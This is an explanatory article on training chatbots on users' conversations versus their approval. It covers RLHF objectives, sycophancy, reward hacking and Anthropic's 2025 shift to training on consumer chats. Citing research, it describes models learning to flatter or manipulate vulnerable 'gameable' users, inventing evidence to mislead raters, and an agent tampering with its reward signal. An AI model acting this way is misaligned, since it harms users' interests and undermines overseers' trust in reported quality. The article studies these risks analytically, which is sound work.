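# Training chatbots on users' conversations and training them on users' approval

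## How chatbots learn from people, and where a user's conversation can enter

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, trained by its developer to hold a conversation. Training requires a lot of material from people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Users became a large source once chatbots were widely used. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default, and in 2025 Anthropic began to train on consumer chats unless the user opts out.

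A logged conversation contains what the user and the chatbot wrote. Often it also contains signs that the user approved of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, an accepted edit, or a pleased reply. A company can train a model on the words and ignore the approval, or it can train the model to win approval. These two practices change the model in different ways.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer gathers a huge body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the model to predict each token from the ones before it. In its public notice on model training, Anthropic compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. A model at this stage continues the text it is given, which doesn't always answer a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3,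 an OpenAI model that had only been pre-trained, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories.

In the next stage, the developer pairs requests with good replies and trains the model to imitate the replies by predicting them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), both people and existing models write these examples for ChatGPT.

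The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and the developer changes the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Unlike imitation, which keeps a model close to what people have already written, reinforcement learning can move it towards answers that nobody wrote or asked for, as long as they score well. The source of the score therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and in choosing them it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

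People cannot score every answer in a long training run. Developers therefore have people judge a sample, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine answers to one request and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

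$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the human choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then raises, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave it at the end of the imitation stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model.

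The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to train the chatbot to exploit them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons into halves, built a reward model from each half, trained a chatbot against one of the two and scored its answers with both. The scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the chatbot was learning to score well on that particular model. This is a mild case of reward hacking, raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not want.

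The formulas don't specify whose judgments to use. The judgments may come from paid contractors, another language model, or the user in the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model's judgments, and crowdworkers found models trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback. An outside rater is a paid person or a grading model that scores answers without being the user in the conversation.

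### One conversation, five uses

Suppose a user, Joan, tells a chatbot that she has four months' savings and wants to leave her job at a dental practice to sell candles full time, and asks whether she should do it now. The chatbot answers that few people have her passion and that she should trust it. Joan replies, "Thank you, I needed to hear that," and clicks the thumbs-up. The company's log now contains her request, the chatbot's answer, her reply and her click.

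The company can use the log simply as text to imitate. In pre-training, the model would learn to predict both Joan's words and the chatbot's. In the imitation stage, it would normally learn to reproduce only the chatbot's answer. Neither stage uses her click, so the model isn't rewarded for having pleased her. It may well pick up the faults of the old answer, and perhaps details of Joan's life.

The company could instead discard the old answer and keep only Joan's request. It gives the model her question again, collects several new answers and has an outside rater score them. A rater who notices the four months' savings may prefer an answer that asks how many candles she sells in a month, and may mark down an answer like the one she was grateful for. Joan supplies the question but has no part in the scoring. Imitating her conversation and reusing her request are both content use, which means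 training on the text of a conversation without rewarding the model for the user's reaction.

Joan's click first affects training in approval filtering, where the company trains the model to imitate only the logged answers that users approved of. Her answer is included, while a cautious answer that annoyed another user is left out. One round of filtering can only select from what chatbots have already written, which limits how much it can change a model. Repeated rounds can change it more if each new version writes the answers for the next filter. (Answers written by the version of the model now being trained are called on-policy data.) In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded chatbots for thumbs-up from simulated users and saw harmful behaviour emerge. In preliminary experiments, they got similar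 results from a variant of Expert Iteration, a method in which a model repeatedly imitates the best-scoring of its own answers.

An approval reward is a user's thumbs-up, or a reward model's prediction of one, and reinforcement learning trains the model to increase it. The model writes new answers to Joan's question and many others, and the kinds of answer that get a thumbs-up become more common. Anything that makes a user click counts, including flattering her or talking her out of a sensible doubt. This creates a manipulation incentive, meaning that an answer can score higher for changing the user's state or beliefs, apart from its merit. OpenAI added a reward of this kind in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

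Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free for the provider, while contractors must be paid, and that satisfied users are good for business. But a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and the comparison formula above needs pairs. They therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that accepts "good" and "bad" labels on individual answers.

Finally, Joan's use of the chatbot may count in an A/B test, in which the company gives a candidate version of the model to a small share of users and compares how the versions perform. OpenAI's measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, so a user can influence the result without clicking anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of New York Times reporting, attributes one version's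 success in OpenAI's 2025 tests to users coming back more often.

An A/B vote helps decide which finished version of a model is released, but it doesn't change the model itself. Choosing among a few versions puts much less pressure on a model's behaviour than a reward that adjusts the model after every batch of answers. The vote can still do damage if one version has become sycophantic for some other reason, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because users may prefer it for its sycophancy.

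A company can use the same conversation in several of these ways, and Joan would have trouble finding out which. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 confirms that chats and coding sessions may go into training if the user allows it or sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. It also lists "prompts and preference data" among the material for reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whose preferences these are. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* is a little more definite, saying that the company's human feedback comes from AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), employees, and users whose settings permit it.

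### InstructGPT: customers asked, contractors rated

InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, is the clearest early example of using customers' requests as training tasks. Most of the requests came from customers on the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a recurring notice warned them that the company might train on what they typed. The team left out requests from customers who had built the models into working products, and removed personal information from the training set. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, judged the models' answers.

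| Stage | Customers' prompts | Contractors' prompts | Source of the answers or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,430 | 11,295 | Contractors wrote the answers |
| Reward model | 26,584 | 6,623 | Contractors ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | The reward model scored the model's answers |

Customers wrote only about 11% of the training prompts for imitation, but 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The first figure is low because early customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors had to write some to get the project going. No stage of training used customers' opinions of the answers. The headline result, that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, is also based on contractors' preferences.

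This arrangement loses information because contractors have to guess what a stranger wanted without seeing the setting in which the request arose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses may be wrong, and their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Somebody rating answers to Joan would not know whether she had a working spouse or a buyer lined up. But an answer that praises Joan's courage is much less likely to appeal to a contractor's hopes than to Joan's, because the contractor is not the one thinking of quitting.

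Outside raters have their own preferences, and the model learns them. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed that order only for the final evaluations. It also told them to favour humility, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

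### Anthropic's crowdworkers rated their own conversations

Anthropic's early work is an exception to this division. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to chat with a model about any text-based task they liked. At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation went on from there. The person asking was the person rating. (For a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two, so there a choice marked something to avoid.)

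Anthropic also repeated this process in a loop. For about five weeks, it retrained its models roughly weekly on new comparisons and gave the updated versions to the workers, who supplied the next comparisons. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, workers clearly preferred a model whose training data included these later rounds, along with replies preselected by a reward model, to one trained only on the initial data. This is good evidence that such a loop produces answers its raters like, but whether those answers are also better depends on what the raters notice.

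Anthropic told the workers that lying is not helpful, but the workers often missed broken web links and preferred the replies containing them. The reward models had a related weakness. In one test, they scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search.

An outside rater might have made the same mistakes, and the study has little evidence on whether taking part in a conversation changes how someone rates it. The closest evidence comes from a trial in which workers reviewed one another's conversations. Reviewers tended to agree less with workers who often discussed difficult topics, but Bai and colleagues could not assume that either side was correct. They attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of the choices, and it is weak evidence that talking to the model had swayed workers in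 its favor.

The crowdworkers also differed from ordinary users. Anthropic paid them, gave them written guidance on honesty and asked them to compare two replies side by side, and most of them presumably had little at stake in the advice. Joan saw only one reply, had no guidance on how to judge it, and was thinking of leaving her job.

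## Why rewarding the user's reaction gives a model reason to influence the user

The possible uses of Joan's conversation differ in the quantity that training increases, and some notation helps state the difference exactly. As before, $x$ is a request, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to that request. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever is in its subscript.

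### Three objectives

A company that imitates its log raises the likelihood of the logged text:

$$J_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

$D$ is the log, a fixed set of requests and the answers that followed them. The probability of the whole log is a product of many small numbers, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A logged answer adds −2.3 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 10%, and −0.7 at 50%.

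If the company keeps only the requests and has an outside rater score new answers, it raises the expected score:

$$J_{\text{rater}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big]$$

Here $y\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the model in training writes the answer itself, and $s(x,y)$ is the rater's score for it.

An approval reward needs more symbols, because the person who asked also reads the answer and judges it:

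$$J_{\text{user}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim P,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; u'\sim T(\cdot \mid u,x,y)}\big[a(u',x,y)\big]$$

$P$ is the population of users with their requests, and $u$ is a user's state of mind before reading the answer, including beliefs, mood and plans. Reading the answer moves the user to a new state $u'$, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible new state. $a(u',x,y)$ is the probability that a user in state $u'$ approves.

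The first two objectives are textbook forms. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) presents them side by side, where "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, another name for the imitation stage. The idea of a judge whose state the system can change comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

Under $J_{\text{text}}$, the answer is already recorded, and the model can only raise or lower its probability. Under $J_{\text{rater}}$, the rater judges a new answer that Joan never reads. Under $J_{\text{user}}$, Joan judges the new answer herself, and the answer also affects, through $T$, the state she is in when she judges it. The answer can therefore score higher either by being better or by leaving Joan in a state in which she approves more readily.

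Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a general test for whether a system has an incentive to influence something in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if it lies on a path of arrows from the system's decision to its reward. Joan's state of mind lies on such a path under $J_{\text{user}}$ but not under the other two. The test can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. If every user approved of answers strictly on their merits, the path through $u'$ would still exist but would make no difference to the reward.

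### Replacing the user with a prediction

When the approval reward is a reward model's prediction of a thumbs-up, no user reads the new answers during training, so it might seem that the chatbot can no longer earn reward by influencing the user.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) examines why recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show in a feed, can have an incentive to change a user's opinions. It attributes the incentive to the fact that content changes the user's opinions, which then affect the clicks that count as reward. It proposes instead rewarding the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. *Agent Incentives* (2021) confirms with a formal criterion that this removes the incentive to control opinions, while leaving the system a reason to deliver content the user wants.

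*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out, however, that companies commonly build such a model from past user data, and the clicks in that data came after the content had already influenced the users. A reward model trained on thumbs-up has the same flaw. Joan clicked after reading that few people have her passion, so a model that predicts her click well has to account for the effect of reading that. Nobody logs how Joan would have rated the answer if it hadn't influenced her. The reward model therefore estimates $a(u',x,y)$ averaged over $u'$, the same quantity as before.

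### Two per cent of users

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 98% of users are ordinary and approve of a candid answer with probability 0.6 and a flattering one with probability 0.5. The other 2% are what Williams and colleagues call gameable users, who can be led to approve of answers that harm them. They approve of a candid answer with probability 0.2 and a flattering one with probability 0.9.

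| Behaviour of the model | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for everyone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.592 |
| Flattery for everyone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.508 |
| Flattery for gameable users only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.606 |

If a model has to treat everyone alike, it gets the most approval by being candid, but if it can tell users apart, it gets more by flattering only the 2% who are gameable. Training on approval therefore rewards the model for targeting them. On the company's charts this would look like a small improvement of 14 more approvals per thousand conversations, all from the 20 gameable users, whose approvals rise from 4 to 18.

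The model can gain from flattery even if it can't reliably identify gameable users. Flattering a gameable user gains 0.7 and flattering an ordinary one loses 0.1, so flattery raises the expected reward when the chance that a user is gameable is above one in eight. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue lifts the chance above that threshold when it is more than seven times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A remark such as "you're the only one I can talk to" could plausibly be such a cue.

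The rarity of gameable users doesn't offer much protection either. The reward and the penalty for moving away from the earlier model both apply to each request separately. At the optimum, the odds of flattery are the earlier odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the approval that flattery gains with that user and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the earlier model flatters 5% of the time, and cues perfectly distinguish gameable users from everyone else. Flattery then rises to about 98% of answers for gameable users and falls to about 2% for everyone else, whatever the proportion of gameable users. In a real training run the proportion would matter somewhat, since rare cases produce fewer updates, but when Williams and colleagues made 2% of their simulated users gameable, their models still learned to target them.

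If an outside rater instead scores the replies to the same requests, giving candour 0.8 and flattery 0.3 regardless of who asked, flattering the 2% lowers the average score from 0.8 to 0.79. The model may be just as able to recognise a gameable user, but doing so doesn't raise its reward.

### Approval filtering is reinforcement learning in another form

A company might hope to avoid all this by imitating only approved answers, with no reward at all.

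Suppose that 5% of the logged answers to gameable users are flattering, or 50 out of 1,000, and the rest are candid. These users approve of 45 of the flattering answers (90%) and 190 of the candid ones (20%), so flattery makes up 45 of the 235 answers that pass the filter, or about 19%. If the model imitates those answers perfectly and writes the answers for the next round, flattery makes up about 52% of the answers that pass the second filter, and about 83% after a third round. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. With ordinary users the multiplier is 0.5/0.6, and three rounds reduce flattery from 5% to about 3%. The filter therefore teaches the model to treat the two groups differently, even though no step of the procedure uses a score.

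Basic reinforcement learning takes an answer the model has just written and adjusts the model in the direction that makes that answer more likely, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, by an amount proportional to the reward. Imitating the answer adjusts the model in the same direction. If the reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, approved answers get a full step and the others get none, which is the same as keeping only the approved answers and imitating them. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves this equivalence for any reward of zero or one.

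Two details can make filtering differ from ordinary reinforcement learning. The first is how many answers the company collects. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) considers sampling answers to a request until a set number are acceptable. Training on those answers raises the logarithm of the success rate, which gives extra weight to requests where success is rare. With the numbers above, gameable users approve of 23.5% of the answers they get at the start and ordinary users approve of 59.5%, so this filter would weight gameable users' requests about two and a half times as heavily as ordinary users'.

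The result also depends on who wrote the answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary imitation as the special case in which every kept answer has a reward of +1 and the data don't depend on the model. A company that filters one old log and collects no new answers is in this position, and flattery stays at 19% however long it trains. Flattery climbs to 83% only if the company trains on new answers from the current model (on-policy data).

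*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies image generators that offer users several pictures to choose from. It proves that if developers keep retraining on the chosen pictures over many rounds, the process maximises the expected value of whatever reward the choices reflect. That is good if the choices reflect quality, but the choices of the gameable users in the example reflect flattery.

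### When influence is welcome

One reasonable objection is that a model isn't always at fault when it earns approval by changing the user. A good answer to Joan would also change her mind. If the chatbot showed her that she needs to sell 900 candles a month to cover her rent, and she thanked it for saving her from a mistake, it would have earned her thumbs-up by changing her mind, and would deserve it.

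In Carroll and colleagues' formal model, a person's evaluations depend on a "cognitive state" that the system's actions can alter, so the person may judge the same action good in one state and bad in another. They define a system as having an incentive to influence a person if every optimal course of action changes how that person's evaluations develop, compared with how they would develop if the system did nothing. This definition covers teaching as well as manipulation.

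In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now rates this at −100, but once converted he rates further conspiracy content at +100 each time. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the original Bob or the converted one is right, and Carroll and colleagues note that a different story attached to the same numbers can make the influence look desirable.

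Rewarding a thumbs-up on a single answer can still give a system reason to influence Bob. A shorter horizon removes some kinds of influence, since the system has too little time to change him gradually, but Carroll and colleagues show that others remain even when the system considers only one step. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and does its damage later, beyond a short horizon. And if Bob gives the rating after he has been influenced, converting him can raise the reward within a single step. They call this objective "final reward" and compare ordinary training on human preferences to it, because raters judge answers after reading them. The comparison fits a user's thumbs-up even better, since the answer concerns the user's own plans and feelings.

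They then examine eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. For instance, a chatbot that judged everything by the person's initial state would keep serving wishes the person has since outgrown. Their most cautious proposal allows influence only if the person, in every state they could reach, would prefer the result to having no AI system. In some of their examples, the only system that meets this condition is one that does nothing.

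The objection is correct, and removing every influence on users would remove much of what makes a chatbot useful. But $J_{\text{user}}$ has no term for whether Joan changed her mind for good reasons. It gives the same reward whether a calculation or praise persuaded her, and praise is often easier to produce.

### Outside raters can be misled too

A rater also reads the answer and may be swayed if it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used reinforcement learning to train models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program.

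People accepted the models' work more often after the models were trained, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the work was barely more correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

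This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories off early. In about 86–88% of cases, the model in training saw too little of the story to determine the right answer, and the reward model saw none of it. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. They repeated one version of the story task with full texts and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

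Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgments, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, arguing that busy raters don't check long documents. Their study is still fair evidence that training with raters who can't check an answer produces answers that mislead people. It provides little evidence about how often this happens in competent training with raters who can. These limits also affect the work on user feedback, because Williams and colleagues (Carroll among them) cited the human results to support their simulations.

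Having a contractor rate the answers instead of Joan doesn't guarantee candour, because outside raters may also like agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that this preference strengthens some kinds of sycophancy during training.

When someone other than the user rates an answer, the model normally has no information about that person. As Williams and colleagues argue, it therefore can't exploit the rater's particular weaknesses, only those that are common among raters. Suppose, in the earlier example, that 2% of the *raters* are gameable, with the same tastes as before, and that the company assigns raters at random. The model may learn a great deal about Joan from her message, but it learns nothing about the rater. Candour earns 0.592 and flattery 0.508 for every request, and the model can no longer earn 0.606 by flattering only the gameable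 2%. Flattery would earn more than candour only if more than one rater in eight were gameable, and then the model would flatter everybody, which a company is much more likely to notice.

The argument depends on the chatbot not knowing the rater. Williams and colleagues make an exception for Anthropic's early crowdworkers, whose messages gave the model clues about who they were. A single grading model is a less obvious exception. Because it grades every answer, the chatbot can learn its quirks over the whole training run, though those quirks have nothing to do with any particular user. And if a company asks its raters to guess what Joan would have enjoyed hearing, their scores will restore some of the incentive that using independent raters had removed.

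### Retraining on a log that the model has shaped

Training on the content of conversations doesn't reward approval, but over several rounds the model begins to affect the log it is trained on. If a chatbot's answers draw some people back and drive others away, the next log contains more from those who stayed, asking for the kinds of things they have learned to ask for. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect, in which a system causes a change in its own input data. The shift can be harmless or even desirable, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions. It becomes a worry when a system can improve its results by making people easier to predict.

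Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning systems would exploit a chance to make their later tasks easier without being told to. In one test, a program predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction was always zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the noise from the other at the next step, so a worse prediction made the next task easier. Programs almost never learned to do this under ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make one prediction worse so that the next would be easier.

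A simulated news site gave similar results. Users grew more interested in whatever topic the site showed them, and satisfied users came back more often. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained with the outer loop changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

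These are toy experiments, and Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users' interests into the simulation. Plain retraining mostly didn't lead the models to act on the incentive, and the problem came from selecting among versions. The experiments therefore don't support the broader claim that retraining on your own users' data leads to manipulation. But AI companies do select among versions. A company that trains several candidates on its chat logs and keeps the one that brings users back most often is running an outer loop, though with far fewer candidates and rounds than in the experiments.

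Removing the incentive doesn't necessarily remove the influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) used the same news simulation with an objective designed to give no credit for changing users. Users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topic. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) combined this loop with approval filtering. A model's outputs shape people's preferences, the new preferences determine which outputs people keep, and those outputs train the next model. Earlier theory of such retraining had treated the preferences as fixed.

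### An incentive is not a goal

The argument so far is about what training rewards, which is easily confused with what a model wants. Krueger and colleagues offer terms that help separate the two. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* if the learning method would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. A system could meet all three conditions without any concept of manipulation.

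The filtering example doesn't assume that the model has a goal of winning people over. Flattery went from 5% to 83% because some answers happened to flatter and the people who received them clicked. If the model had never written a flattering answer to a gameable user, filtering would have had no flattery to amplify. A model with that goal would be different and more worrying, since it might find new ways to win people over, or do so where no reward followed. Training on approval might produce such a model, but we can't tell from the formula for $J_{\text{user}}$ whether it has. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to the training objective for this reason, and add that a system can often do something well before it understands what it is doing.

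A training objective alone is not enough to predict a model's behaviour. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained two versions of one learning method on identical feedback, one of them without a correction for how often it tried each action, and the two settled on different behaviour. Finding out what a trained model does, and why, requires testing it. Whether the flattery was planned or habitual makes little difference to Joan.

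### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues looked for a way to train a system on approval that the system can tamper with. One of their examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and might learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings.

Their solution is to separate the action that the system takes from the action that it gets feedback on. At each step the system draws two actions independently from its current behaviour. It carries out one of them, $y$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Only the rating of $k$ affects training. Suppose that carrying out $y$ inflates the supervisor's ratings by some amount $c$. The average update is then

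$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

where $\delta(k)$ is the honest rating of $k$. The inflation drops out because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. It raises the rating of every possible $k$ equally, and probabilities have to add up to one, so a uniform push on all of them has no net effect. The system gets no credit for inflating the ratings, even if nobody notices that it did.

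The experiments used a three-dimensional game in which a character collects apples and the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. The character can push the blocks and so change its own score. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. Training on approval of each action as the character took it reduced tampering to 18%. Decoupling the approval from the action taken reduced it to 6%, the same rate as for a character trained on feedback it couldn't alter. A program with access to the true score gave the approval, so the approval was never wrong.

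The chatbot equivalent would be showing Joan one answer and having her rate another. If the answer she reads only puts her in a good mood, she will rate any second answer more generously, and decoupling cancels the effect. But if it convinces her that the candle business will succeed, she will prefer a second answer that agrees. The inflation then depends on what she is rating, so the equation above no longer holds. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise the ratings of similar actions "self-aggrandizing", and they think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

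In the game, a supervisor can judge a proposed push before the block moves. Conversation is harder because Joan has to read the second answer to rate it, and reading an answer is how it affects her. The company could ask somebody else to read and rate it, but then the rating would come from an outside rater instead of Joan.

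## Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumer chats

The company that runs the chatbot decides whether Joan's thumbs-up becomes a reward. The obvious place to look is the company's data terms, its published rules on what it may do with users' data. Anthropic's terms are worth reading closely because in August 2025 the company reversed its rule on conversations but left its rule on ratings almost unchanged.

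### The rule before August 2025

In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect that February, Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' non-public material, with two exceptions. First, it could use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting violations of its rules and to train models for its trust and safety team. Second, it could use feedback "however we choose". Feedback meant suggestions and ratings, and when a user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stored the related conversation with the rating.

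According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you*, from December 2024, Anthropic told users about its use of rated chats in its privacy policy and in a dialog box that appeared when they gave feedback. Axios called the approach "opt-in".

Some users had also volunteered their data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for the Claude 4 models, in which Anthropic describes how it built and tested them. The card lists data from users who had "opted in to have their data used for training". The models' web data ran to March 2025, so the card dates from when the old rule applied. Its wording could cover people who had joined a testing programme, people who had clicked a rating button, or both.

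So if Joan had asked Claude about her candle business in early 2025, Anthropic could have trained on the conversation if she clicked the thumbs-up, but normally not if she only read the answer.

### What changed

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train on consumer chats and coding sessions if users allowed it. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the programming tool Claude Code from those accounts. It did not apply to commercial services, such as Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API through which other companies build on Claude. Anthropic would use only new or resumed chats, and deleting a chat would keep it out of future training.

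Anthropic also extended how long it keeps the chats of users who allow training, from 30 days to five years. It still keeps everyone else's chats for 30 days. It keeps feedback for five years, whatever the user has chosen about training. This may explain a mistake in Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* (2025), which told readers that Anthropic keeps their data for five years whether or not they opt out. For users who opt out, that is true only of chats they have rated.

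MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that existing users had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later moved the date to 8 October. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a running list of revisions, records the new date as a "minor" update and gives no reason for it.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) now allows the company to train on what users type and what Claude answers "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". The two old exceptions remain. In 2024 they were the main ways for a private chat to get into training, and now they allow Anthropic to train on a chat even if the user has opted out. The safety exception now covers work to "advance our safety research" as well as enforcement.

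The table shows when Anthropic may train on a consumer chat.

| Conversation | Before the change | Now, with the training switch on | Now, with the training switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without a rating | No | Yes, if new or resumed | No |
| Chat with a rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat flagged for a safety review | To enforce its rules | Yes | To enforce its rules and for safety research |

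If a user turns the training switch off and later clicks the thumbs-up, the click overrides the switch for that conversation. Anthropic explains in its consumer help page, *Is my data used for model training?*, that it stores the entire conversation with a rating, along with any custom style or preferences the user has set. According to the same page, the company excludes incognito chats from training even when the switch is on. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the chat.

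In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic promises to leave a user's new and stored chats out of future training runs once she turns off the model improvement setting. Turning it off doesn't remove chats from models that are already trained or from training runs that have already started.

### A choice with a preset answer

Anthropic presented the change as something it was giving users. It began its announcement with "We're now giving users the choice" and told them they were always in control of the setting. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up, and after the deadline they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude.

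ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes the pop-up's prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already set to "On". Anyone who pressed the button without changing the switch agreed to both the new terms and training. A "Not now" option only postponed the decision. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classifies the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out and groups it with similar practices at other AI companies that have raised concerns about user agency. Wheeler wrote it for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. The title of The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* (2025) also describes the change as a move to opt-out.

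The press disagreed about whether the setting was on "by default". Tom's Guide reported that it was, for both new and existing accounts, while ICAI wrote that new users must actively choose. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* said that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically, but also told readers to switch the option off before tapping "Accept".

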